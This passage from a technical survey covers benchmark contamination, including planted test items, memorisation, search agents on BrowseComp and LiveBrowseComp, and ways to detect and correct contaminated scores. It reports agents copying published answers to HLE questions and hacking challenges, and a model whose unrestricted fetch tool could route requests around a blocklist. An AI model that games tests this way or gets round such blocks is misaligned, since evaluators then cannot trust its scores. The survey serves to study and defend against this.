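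Factual questions were the most affected. Only 30% of the items were planted, so a 24-point rise in the overall PopQA score means that accuracy on the planted questions rose by about 80 points. The test format probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks. PopQA requires the model to produce a name, and a model that has not learned the name will almost always be wrong. MMLU offers four choices and WinoGrande two, so the model would have got many of those items right even if they had not been planted.

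Memorisation also depends on the size of the model and of the training set. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model memorised items after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. When this larger model was trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised its accuracy on PopQA. With 500 billion tokens and the same planted text, memorisation was weaker at nearly every number of copies. The number of copies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much other text was in the training set.

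In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, in the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies had almost no effect on the score, but around 100 copies raised it to nearly its maximum. The test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. This is a very large share compared with *Hubble*, where all the planted text together came to 0.08% of the smaller training set.

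Contamination can also change a model before it changes the model's score. Even one copy of MATH in the training data made the reference solutions much more probable. The researchers estimated that no model trained on clean text, whatever its size, could match that probability. Their estimate assumes that a curve fitted to small models continues indefinitely, so it is better read as a sign of how strongly the models responded to one copy.

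### Copies that helped only with the original wording

Schaeffer and colleagues also gave their contaminated models reworded MATH problems and problems with the same wording but different numbers. Scores fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was close to zero. On MuSR, by contrast, learning from some stories carried over to others.

This difference is probably due mostly to the models. Those trained on MATH had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without memorising them. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve two thirds of the MuSR mysteries, using step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model.

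The *Hubble* results suggest that the kind of material also matters. Some of those models were trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions and still could not answer the originals. Others were trained on reworded biographies of invented people. When many copies were planted, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a person's name alone better if the wording varied than if the same text was repeated. This agrees with the finding that models can use rewritten documents more easily than repeated ones, and it means that training text can raise scores on a factual test even when no word filter would match it.

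Changing the format of test items can affect scores. On WinoGrande, models that had seen items as multiple-choice questions did worse when the same items appeared as fill-in-the-blank sentences, and their accuracy fell further the more copies they had seen.

Long memorised answers are also easier to disrupt than short ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models trained on data containing 316 copies of MATH, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. The largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on those with solutions of 400 tokens, since one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of the memorised text. Answers to factual questions are usually only a few tokens long, so raising the temperature would remove less of the advantage from memorisation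 on tests such as Natural Questions.

### How models forget planted items

Models can lose most of what they memorised if training continues without it. In one set of *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues put all the copies of the items in a single part of the training run. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised the items when the copies were in the first quarter, but when they were in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained with the copies spread over the whole run.

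*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) had already studied how scores change when exact copies of test questions are inserted at random points in pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that the effect grew with the number of copies and faded as training continued. But the model still had a statistically significant advantage on questions with 144 copies after further training on five times the amount of text usually considered optimal for its size. The smallest number of copies also seemed to have a lasting effect, although intermediate numbers did not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

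Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training on new text improved clean models on MATH but made contaminated ones worse, because it diluted the copies of the test in their training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems similarly made the reference solutions more probable for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and less probable for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models did learn something general, since they usually improved on problems with changed numbers, but they lost more by forgetting the test.

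A model may forget test questions scattered through old web pages, but it is less likely to forget duplicates in the fine-tuning data, which it sees near the end of training.

### Correcting a contaminated score

Deleting contaminated items can also distort a score when those items are unusually easy or hard. In Olmo's data, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so deleting the problems with duplicates would leave a harder test.

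In the spiking study, Wei and colleagues measured this on MMLU with heavily repeated items. When the planted items were easy ones that the model would mostly have got right anyway, the uncorrected score was wrong by only 0.5 points. Giving less weight to items that looked memorised increased the error to 7.5 points. When the planted items were hard, the uncorrected score was wrong by 29.2 points, and the same method reduced the error only to 22.3 points.

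They propose that developers plant a few test items in the training data on purpose, a practice they call spiking. Because the developers know which items they planted, they can work out how likely any other item is to be memorised, given its score on a membership test. The corrected accuracy on *n* items is then

(1/n) Σ [ mᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · yᵢ ]

where mᵢ is the estimated probability that the model trained on item *i*, cᵢ is the estimated probability that it would have been right without having done so, and yᵢ is 1 if its answer was right and 0 if not. The formula keeps the real result for items that look clean and substitutes an estimate for those that look memorised. A second language model supplies the estimates of cᵢ, based on how hard it finds each item.

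When contamination was heavy and spread at random, this reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 1.8. When the contaminated items were mostly hard, an error of 15.4 points remained, and when they were mostly easy, the correction made the error larger. Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the membership test, but the estimates of difficulty needed several hundred. The simulations covered only exact copies. They also counted any gain on items without copies as real ability, so the method would not correct the 20-point rise on the other half of MuSR.

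### Cases where contamination made little difference

Contamination does not always inflate a score noticeably. The IronLLM team removed every test item their searches had flagged and rescored their 654-million-parameter model.

| Test | All items | Flagged items removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 76.9 | −1.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 37.6 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 47.3 | 47.0 | −0.3 |
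| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.6 | 75.7 | +0.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 49.4 | 49.7 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (exams) | 60.4 | 61.0 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exams) | 42.1 | 43.1 | +1.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 45.0 | 47.3 | +2.3 |

Removing the flagged items raised five of the eight scores, but it should have lowered most of them if those items had inflated the scores. Based on the planting experiments, we would expect this result for a small model trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, because a few copies of a test item would be a tiny share of its training data.

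The comparison cannot detect every kind of contamination. The team searched the pretraining text only for shared wording, so test items paraphrased there would have stayed in the cleaned tests. They also chose not to count training items that resembled a test item but had been written independently, though Spiesberger and colleagues would call many of these semantic duplicates. Every MBPP problem had such a duplicate in Olmo's data, so the MBPP items treated as clean may have been contaminated.

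## Overlap and memory in AI agents that search the web

DPR and FiD looked up each question once in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, opens pages on the live web, and repeats this until it answers. Of the 2020 systems, those with retrieval did best on new questions, but two problems could weaken that advantage for agents. An agent may have memorized the answer in training and search only to confirm it, in which case its score partly measures memory. An agent may also find the test question and answer online, which is called search-time contamination.

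### Search questions that models answer from memory

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025, is a common test for search agents. Each question gives indirect clues to something obscure, so that the answer is hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for the title of a publication that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations and has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal.

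*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by a team from Harbin Institute of Technology and the social-media company Xiaohongshu, tested six recent models on BrowseComp without tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. Across BrowseComp and three other tests for agents, the average was 38.9%.

These figures are higher than a single attempt would give, because the team counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax's average per attempt could therefore be as low as 11%. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain. Even so, some models can clearly answer many BrowseComp questions without a search.

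Memory in this sense can include test questions seen in training as well as general knowledge. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues ran older models without search on 830 BrowseComp questions, and most scored below 8%. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored 19.5% and 26.2%, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained them on BrowseComp. The Harbin team argues that a model can also work out answers from broad knowledge without having seen the questions. Closed-book scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

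### A fixed collection in place of the web

Chen and colleagues wanted a test in which every agent searches the same documents. The web changes from month to month, and commercial search engines do not disclose how they rank pages, so two BrowseComp scores may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the agents. They built their collection as follows:

1. They gave o3 each question together with its answer and had it search the web for pages supporting each clue.
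2. Fourteen students checked the pages, marked the text that supported each clue, and looked for further pages where something was missing. They also labelled the "gold" documents, which contain the final answer.
3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones. The researchers ran these through Google and added the results as distracting documents.

The resulting collection has 100,195 documents for 830 questions. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are gold. The table shows accuracy in percent with no search, with BM25 keyword search, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever.

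| Model | No search | Keyword search | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |

Search adds 32 to 44 points with the better retriever. The last three models answer almost nothing without documents, so memory cannot account for most of their scores. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents at once, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, so most of its errors with search came from not finding the right text.

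A fixed collection also keeps out web pages that reprint the test, as long as its makers do not include any. But a model can still answer from memory. The 830 questions are also not a random sample of BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues dropped the other 436 mainly because o3 failed to supply evidence, they could not download a page, or the annotators could not complete the evidence. The remaining questions are probably better documented than those dropped.

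### Searching after the evidence is gone

Because the documents are labeled, researchers can remove only the evidence, as the Harbin team did with BrowseComp-Plus. Their agents could search as usual, but found only irrelevant or superficially similar documents. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | No search | Search with evidence removed |
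|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

All six models did worse with a useless search tool than with none. The team concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and falter when they find no confirmation. The team calls this intrinsic knowledge dependence.

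The result is also evidence that what an agent reads has a large effect on its answer, even when it could have answered correctly from memory. If agents had ignored what they read and relied on memory alone, their scores would have stayed near 26%. Instead they fell by three quarters, much as FiD's score collapsed when it was given only random passages.

Some of the fall probably comes from the instructions. The closed-book prompt required models to answer, guessing if necessary, while the default search prompt required them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that found no support and declined to answer would have been following its instructions, and many users would prefer that to a guess, but the scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer.

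In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) provide some evidence that refusals matter. They tested four open models, each on BrowseComp-Plus questions it had previously answered wrongly from memory. With no documents, Gemma-4-31B declined to answer 8.5% of the time and Qwen3.5 2.0%. With on-topic documents that lacked the answer, the rates were 57.8% and 41.8%. The comparison is rough because the models always saw a reminder of their earlier answer in the first condition. The effect also varies by model. gpt-oss-120b declined about 30% of the time in both conditions, and Nemotron almost never declined. The Harbin experiment did not include any of these four models.

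### Where the queries come from

The Harbin team also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries contained information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. The share rose above 60% later in the search.

This pattern fits the idea that agents test their own guesses, but it does not show that guessing is a fault. BrowseComp questions describe people and events without naming them, so any searcher, human or AI, has to propose names and check them. A more worrying finding is that when an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the document's content appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Some documents may have repeated what the agent already knew, but a rate this low suggests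 that agents overlook a good deal of useful evidence.

Pagadala and colleagues tested whether evidence can correct a model's mistaken memory. They recorded a wrong closed-book answer from each model, put it in the conversation as something the model had already said, and varied the documents supplied with it. Without documents, 84% to 95% of the models' definite answers repeated the mistake, depending on how confidently the earlier answer was worded. The share fell to between 59% and 82% with on-topic documents that lacked the answer, and to between 30% and 53% with documents that contained part of the evidence.

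Models did not always correct their errors, even when given documents containing the answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when its input confidently stated its own wrong answer. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. In many of the cases that gpt-oss-120b no longer answered correctly, it refused to answer rather than repeating the error.

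In a smaller experiment, Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches. Putting the right page at the top of the first results often made no difference, because the agent did not open it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. Even then, Nemotron gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs because it kept searching until its budget ran out. The experiment used only about 25 questions per model, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

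More search results are therefore not enough. In another comparison, which used 100 questions, returning 20 results per query instead of five raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points.

### Questions about the last 90 days

An evaluator can limit the role of memory by asking about events that happened after a model's training. LiveBrowseComp, published in May 2026, has 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the Harbin team built the test. The team took the facts from continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They excluded major events, which a model might learn about through later updates, and facts that could still change, such as box-office totals.

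Annotators turned each fact into a puzzle like those in BrowseComp. One question asks for a film by two production companies, the first named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. Three other people then attempted each question, and the team discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Reviewers also searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and removed questions that did not depend on recent information.

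Only one clue in each question has to be recent, and the answer can be older. For example, one question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and ends by asking for the year of a similar flaw in another program. The answer is 2020. A model could guess such an answer by luck, but without search every model scored below 2% on the whole test.

The next table gives scores with search, in percent, averaged over four attempts. All models used the same search tools and the same limits.

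| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
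| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the scores in the results table imply a range of 13.8 to 35.8, with an average of about 29.

Retrieval is still more robust here. With search, the models kept 46% to 73% of their BrowseComp scores. Without it, they lost at least 90% of their BrowseComp-Plus scores, although the test's design more or less guarantees this. The loss with search is still large, and the team attributes it to the removal of memory.

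### How much of the drop is due to memory

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much direct recall can explain. Suppose that a model can answer a share *c* of BrowseComp from memory and finds the answers to a share *s* of the remaining questions by searching. Its score would be

c + (1 − c) · s

On LiveBrowseComp, *c* is close to zero, so the score there estimates *s*. GLM 5.1 scored 33.9% on LiveBrowseComp and 23.3% closed-book, which predicts a BrowseComp score of 23.3 + 0.767 × 33.9 = 49.3%. Its actual BrowseComp score was 68.0%, so recall explains about 15 of the 34 points it lost on LiveBrowseComp. The same calculation explains nearly all of MiniMax's drop, but only 45% to 60% of the drop for the other five models with published closed-book scores. These estimates tend to overstate the role of recall, because *c* counts a question as known if any of four attempts was right.

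Partial knowledge could explain some of the rest. A model that cannot name the answer may still recognise one of the clues and choose a better query. The number of search steps supports this. Agents answered many BrowseComp questions within a few steps, as they would if they started with a good guess, but such quick answers largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

Other explanations do not involve memory. Recent, obscure facts appear on fewer pages, and search engines may not have indexed all those pages yet. The Harbin team tried to rule out a difference in difficulty by having people work on both tests using only web search. The participants could give up on a question only after spending at least two hours on it. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time.

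This is good evidence that the questions are about equally hard for people, but agents do not search the way people do. They received at most ten results per query from a single search service and read pages through a tool that converts them to text. A sports database that a person can browse easily may be hard to read as text. Thin coverage could therefore hurt agents more than people.

The limits on each run may also have mattered. Agents had 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context, and they could not summarise earlier work to free up space. Searches on LiveBrowseComp took longer, so more of them may have hit these limits. The set-up does affect BrowseComp scores. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's own test, but the model scored 67.0% in this study.

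A third possibility is that developers trained their models on BrowseComp or on questions modeled on it, which could raise BrowseComp scores without making the models better at searching in general. A useful control would be a set of questions by the same annotators about equally obscure but older facts. If agents did just as badly on those, recency and memory would not be the main reasons for the drop.

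The change in rankings is weaker evidence for the memory explanation than it first appears. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the change in rankings comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of 0.77 with all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. BrowseComp predicted the order of the other ten models on LiveBrowseComp well, though it predicted their scores poorly.

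Scores on the original BrowseComp have kept rising. Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released*, a newsletter from June 2026, gives 93.3% for a team of agents running Claude Mythos 5. LiveBrowseComp is already becoming less effective at preventing models from answering from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which is later than the facts in the questions. Many of those facts are obscure enough that the models may not have learned them, but only a new closed-book test could confirm that.

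### Finding the test itself online

Search-time contamination is a different problem because the agent doesn't need to know anything in advance, only to find a page that reproduces the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, first measured this for three search agents from Perplexity. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, along with SimpleQA and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

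A question counted as contaminated if the agent retrieved a web address that contained the test's name and was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent working on an HLE question found the official answer, compared it with its own calculation, and gave the official answer instead.

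On HLE, the agents were more accurate on contaminated questions than on clean ones, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. But the contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This comparison is much stronger because each question serves as its own control. Blocking Hugging Face also lowered the most thorough agent's accuracy on contaminated GPQA questions, even though the first comparison had shown no advantage for them.

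If 3.4% of questions lose at most 15 points of accuracy, the total score falls by at most about half a point. That can change rankings at the top of a leaderboard, but it is minor compared with the differences that memory or the choice of retriever can make.

However, the count covers only one website. Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages from before each test's release, which lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. Scores may have dropped because the agents lost access to later pages that discuss the questions, but the restriction would also have removed useful pages unrelated to the tests. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the test.

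### Three kinds of leak

A page about a test does not necessarily give away its answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak and use a different detector for each:

- Metadata: the search results include an address that points to the test or to a site that hosts exam questions. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns.
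- Question context: the agent opens a page with the wording of the question or its source, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest string of characters shared by the page and the question, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer: the page contains both the question and the answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and decides.

On one test, the answer detector found 83.3% of the leaks that human labelers had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, 94.85% of the leaks it reported were real.

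Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The table's third column gives the share of questions for which the agent found an explicit answer, and the last column gives accuracy on questions where no suspicious address appeared.

| Test | Questions | Answer found (%) | No search | With search | With search, no suspicious address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
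| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| HLE (medical) | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 20.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 37.6 |

The older tests tend to leak more, probably because exam-preparation sites have had longer to copy them. The agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

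Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the last two columns for HLE, 24.8% and 20.8%, and it depends on questions with and without a suspicious address being equally hard. This is doubtful, because on MedMCQA and MedQA the agent did better on the questions without a suspicious address, which would mean that contamination had lowered its score. A more likely reason is that agents search longer on hard questions and so come across more pages of every kind.

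The HLE figure is weak for two further reasons. Only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak, so leaked answers could have added at most 2 points. The clean group has 77 questions, so its score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the difference.

Finding explicit answers seems to help an agent. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the questions right when it found such answers, and excluding those questions would lower its score from 87.3% to about 85%. Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's provisional answers at each step. On MedMCQA, these were right 19% of the time just before an explicit leak and 79% just after. The 19% figure understates what the agent knew, because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong. Finding the question without its answer had no consistent effect on accuracy, but it made a later answer leak more likely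 on most of the tests.

Leaks can also be common without changing a score much. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer 60 times, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without it. Valyu, an agent that seems to search mainly curated medical sources, had no leaks on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from research abstracts in one of those sources.

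### Blocking pages and checking transcripts

The simplest defence on the open web is a blocklist, which stops an agent from retrieving certain sites. Some dataset owners also require users to register before downloading, and some include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the text out of training data. Han and colleagues found that these measures often fail. People had uploaded open copies of HLE and GPQA, in some cases with the canary removed.

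The blocklist for HLE in Anthropic's September system card has more than 70 entries, including Hugging Face and several of its mirrors, web archives, a translation service, code-search sites, homework sites and individual social-media posts. Many of these can display a copy of a page that publishes the test, though they do not publish it themselves. The blocklist applies to both search results and the tool that opens pages.

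Anthropic also limits that tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. In internal testing, a model with an unrestricted tool could run its own code through outside web services and make arbitrary requests, which would have bypassed any blocklist. After each run, another model checks the transcripts for answers taken from pages about HLE, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. The card's section on search reports results for HLE and DRACO, a test of research reports, but not for BrowseComp.

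Marking every such answer wrong can lower the score too much, since the agent might have found the answer legitimately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check on BrowseComp that flagged 11 answers from a team of agents as unintended solutions. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. Agents take similar shortcuts on other kinds of test. NIST, the US standards agency, identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding a published solution.

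## How to measure and control overlap in an evaluation

A total score averages over repeated and new questions, so two systems can have similar totals for different reasons. An evaluator can find the repeats afterwards and score them separately, or build the test so that it contains few of them. Neither approach is perfect, so the evaluator also has to estimate how much overlap remains.

### A procedure for reporting scores

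These steps suit any test of factual questions:

1. Define overlap in writing before looking at the scores. Say what counts (for example, a paraphrase with the same answer) and which data to search: fine-tuning questions, development questions, pretraining text, and the documents a retrieval system can reach.
2. Search each of these for possible duplicates, by wording and by meaning.
3. Have people check a random sample of the questions the search flagged and of those it passed as new.
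4. Report the size of each subset and each system's score on it, with a standard error.
5. Compare systems on the same new questions with a paired test.
6. Run each model with and without retrieval.

The first step includes the retrieval system's documents because a quiz page among them can help that system as much as a memorised question-answer pair helps a closed-book model. The definition has to come first because the overlap rate depends heavily on it. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the field share a small open model to classify whether two items are duplicates, and that the makers of training sets publish how many duplicates it finds.

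### What missed duplicates do to the scores

People should check the questions a search has not flagged as well as the ones it has. They often check only the flagged questions because there are fewer of them. To see why this is a problem, suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 test questions repeat a training question and the search misses 90 of those 300. The table gives scores in percent.

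| System | Repeats (300) | New (700) | Total | Apparent score on new questions (790) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 80.0 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 22.4 |
| Retrieval | 70.0 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 43.4 |

The evaluator believes that 790 questions are new, but 90 of them are repeats that the overlap check missed. The closed-book system correctly answers 105 of the 700 new questions and 72 of the 90 repeats, or 177 out of 790 (22%). The retrieval system correctly answers 280 of the new questions and 63 of the repeats, or 343 out of 790 (43%). Its lead on new questions therefore appears to be 21 percentage points, but it is actually 25 (40% versus 15%).

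If *r* is a system's score on repeats, *n* its true score on new questions, and *m* the share of the supposedly new questions that are missed repeats, then

apparent score − n = m · (r − n)

The error is proportional to the overlap gap. Here *m* is 90/790, or 11.4%, so the error adds 7.4 points to the closed-book score and 3.4 to the retrieval score. Missed duplicates therefore inflate the score more for the system that depends more on repeats, and a poor detector makes that dependence look smaller than it is.

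False alarms do less harm than missed repeats. If the detector wrongly flagged 50 new questions at random, the scores on the remaining 650 would still average 15% and 40%, and only the scores on repeats would be wrong. An evaluator who cares mainly about new questions should therefore set the detector to flag too much rather than too little. However, false alarms are seldom random. A detector is more likely to flag questions with common answers, and removing those leaves a harder test.

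A judge can realistically miss 30% of repeats. The one used by Spiesberger and colleagues missed about 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate, although it recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task.

The evaluator can correct for missed repeats by checking a sample. Suppose that people read 200 of the 790 supposedly new questions, compare them with the training data, and find 23 repeats, or 11.5%. Rearranging the formula gives

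n = (apparent score − m · r) / (1 − m)

which is (22.4 − 0.115 × 80) / 0.885, or 14.9%, for the closed-book system. With only 200 questions checked, *m* could plausibly lie anywhere from 7% to 16%, so the corrected score could lie between about 11% and 18%. The correction also assumes that the system does as well on missed repeats as on the ones the detector found. It probably does somewhat worse, because the detector is most likely to miss heavily reworded questions.

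### Comparing systems on the same questions

Two systems that take the same test find many of the same questions easy or hard. A paired test uses this by looking only at the questions on which they disagree. If system A alone is right on *b* questions and system B alone on *c*, out of *N*, the difference between their scores and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / N

SE(d) = √( b + c − (b − c)² / N ) / N

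A 25-point lead on 700 questions is clear by any method. But suppose two retrieval systems get 301 and 280 of the new questions right, a difference of 3 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, so the lead could easily be due to chance. If the systems disagree on only 61 questions, with one right on 41 and the other on 20, a question-by-question comparison gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so the lead is probably real.

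This calculation needs each system's answer to each question, which published totals do not include. The overlap study was possible only because other developers sent Lewis and colleagues their systems' answers.

Current models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often average several runs per question before pairing the scores. Spiesberger and colleagues averaged 20 answers to each of the 125 MuSR stories in the half without duplicates, then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two conditions by size. A gain that is consistent across questions is stronger evidence than a larger average gain that comes from a few of them. Training on duplicates of the other stories raised Olmo's score by 11.4 points, with a p-value of 0.037, and Qwen3-8B's by only 9.9 points, but with a p-value below 0.001.

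Repeating the same questions is not a substitute for adding new ones. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. If the 700 results had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points, but the reported errors for the models in that comparison were 3.5 to 4.5 points. Each model's success rate was at least 80% or at most 20% on about two thirds of the tasks, so further runs would have added little information. Factual questions are probably similar, since a model that gets an actor's name wrong nine times will rarely get it right on the tenth.

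The last step, running a model with and without retrieval, is most informative when the evaluator scores the subsets separately. If the two systems in the invented example were one model with search off and on, search would add 14.5 points to the total score, which would combine a gain of 25 points on new questions with a loss of 10 on repeats.

Anthropic publishes scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam. According to its April 2026 system card, tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 40.0% to 53.1% and Claude Mythos Preview's from 56.8% to 64.7%. In the September card, tools raised Fable 5.1's score from 60.9% to 65.0%. The gain from tools fell from 13 points to 4 as the score without them rose, though Anthropic also changed some settings between the two cards. Better reasoning, more stored knowledge and leaked questions could all raise the score without tools, and the total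 scores don't show how much each contributed. The tools also include code execution, so the gain does not measure search alone.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

New questions tend to be about less familiar subjects, so a low score on them may partly reflect difficulty. One remedy is to compare repeats and new questions that are alike in other respects. The evaluator sorts all the questions by how common the answer is and by type, such as people, dates or places, and measures the gap within each group. The matched gap is

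Σ wₖ · (rₖ − nₖ)

where rₖ and nₖ are the scores on repeats and new questions in group *k*, and wₖ is that group's share of the new questions.

In the invented example, suppose most repeated questions have common answers and most new questions have rare ones. The closed-book system might then score as follows.

| Answers | Number of repeats | Score on repeats (%) | Number of new questions | Score on new questions (%) |
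|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 240 | 85 | 210 | 29 |
| Rare | 60 | 60 | 490 | 9 |
| All | 300 | 80 | 700 | 15 |

The matched gap is 0.3 × 56 + 0.7 × 51, or 52.5 points, compared with 65 before matching. About 12 points of the original gap would come from the mix of answers. Matching also makes the estimate less precise. The score on the 60 rare repeats has a standard error of 6.3 points, which alone gives the matched gap a standard error of more than 4 points. Matching on each further feature divides the questions into smaller groups, and matching cannot correct for features that nobody has measured.

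A second way to estimate difficulty is to test a reference system that cannot have seen the repeats, for example because its training data is public and contains none of them. If this system scored 35% on the repeats and 20% on the new questions, the repeats would be 15 points easier for reasons other than memory, and memory would account for the other 50 points of the closed-book system's 65-point gap. The subtraction assumes that difficulty affects both systems equally. It also fails if the reference system is too weak. The smallest nanochat models answer almost nothing without documents, so they would score about the same on both subsets even if one were easier. People can also serve as the reference, as they did in *LiveBrowseComp*.

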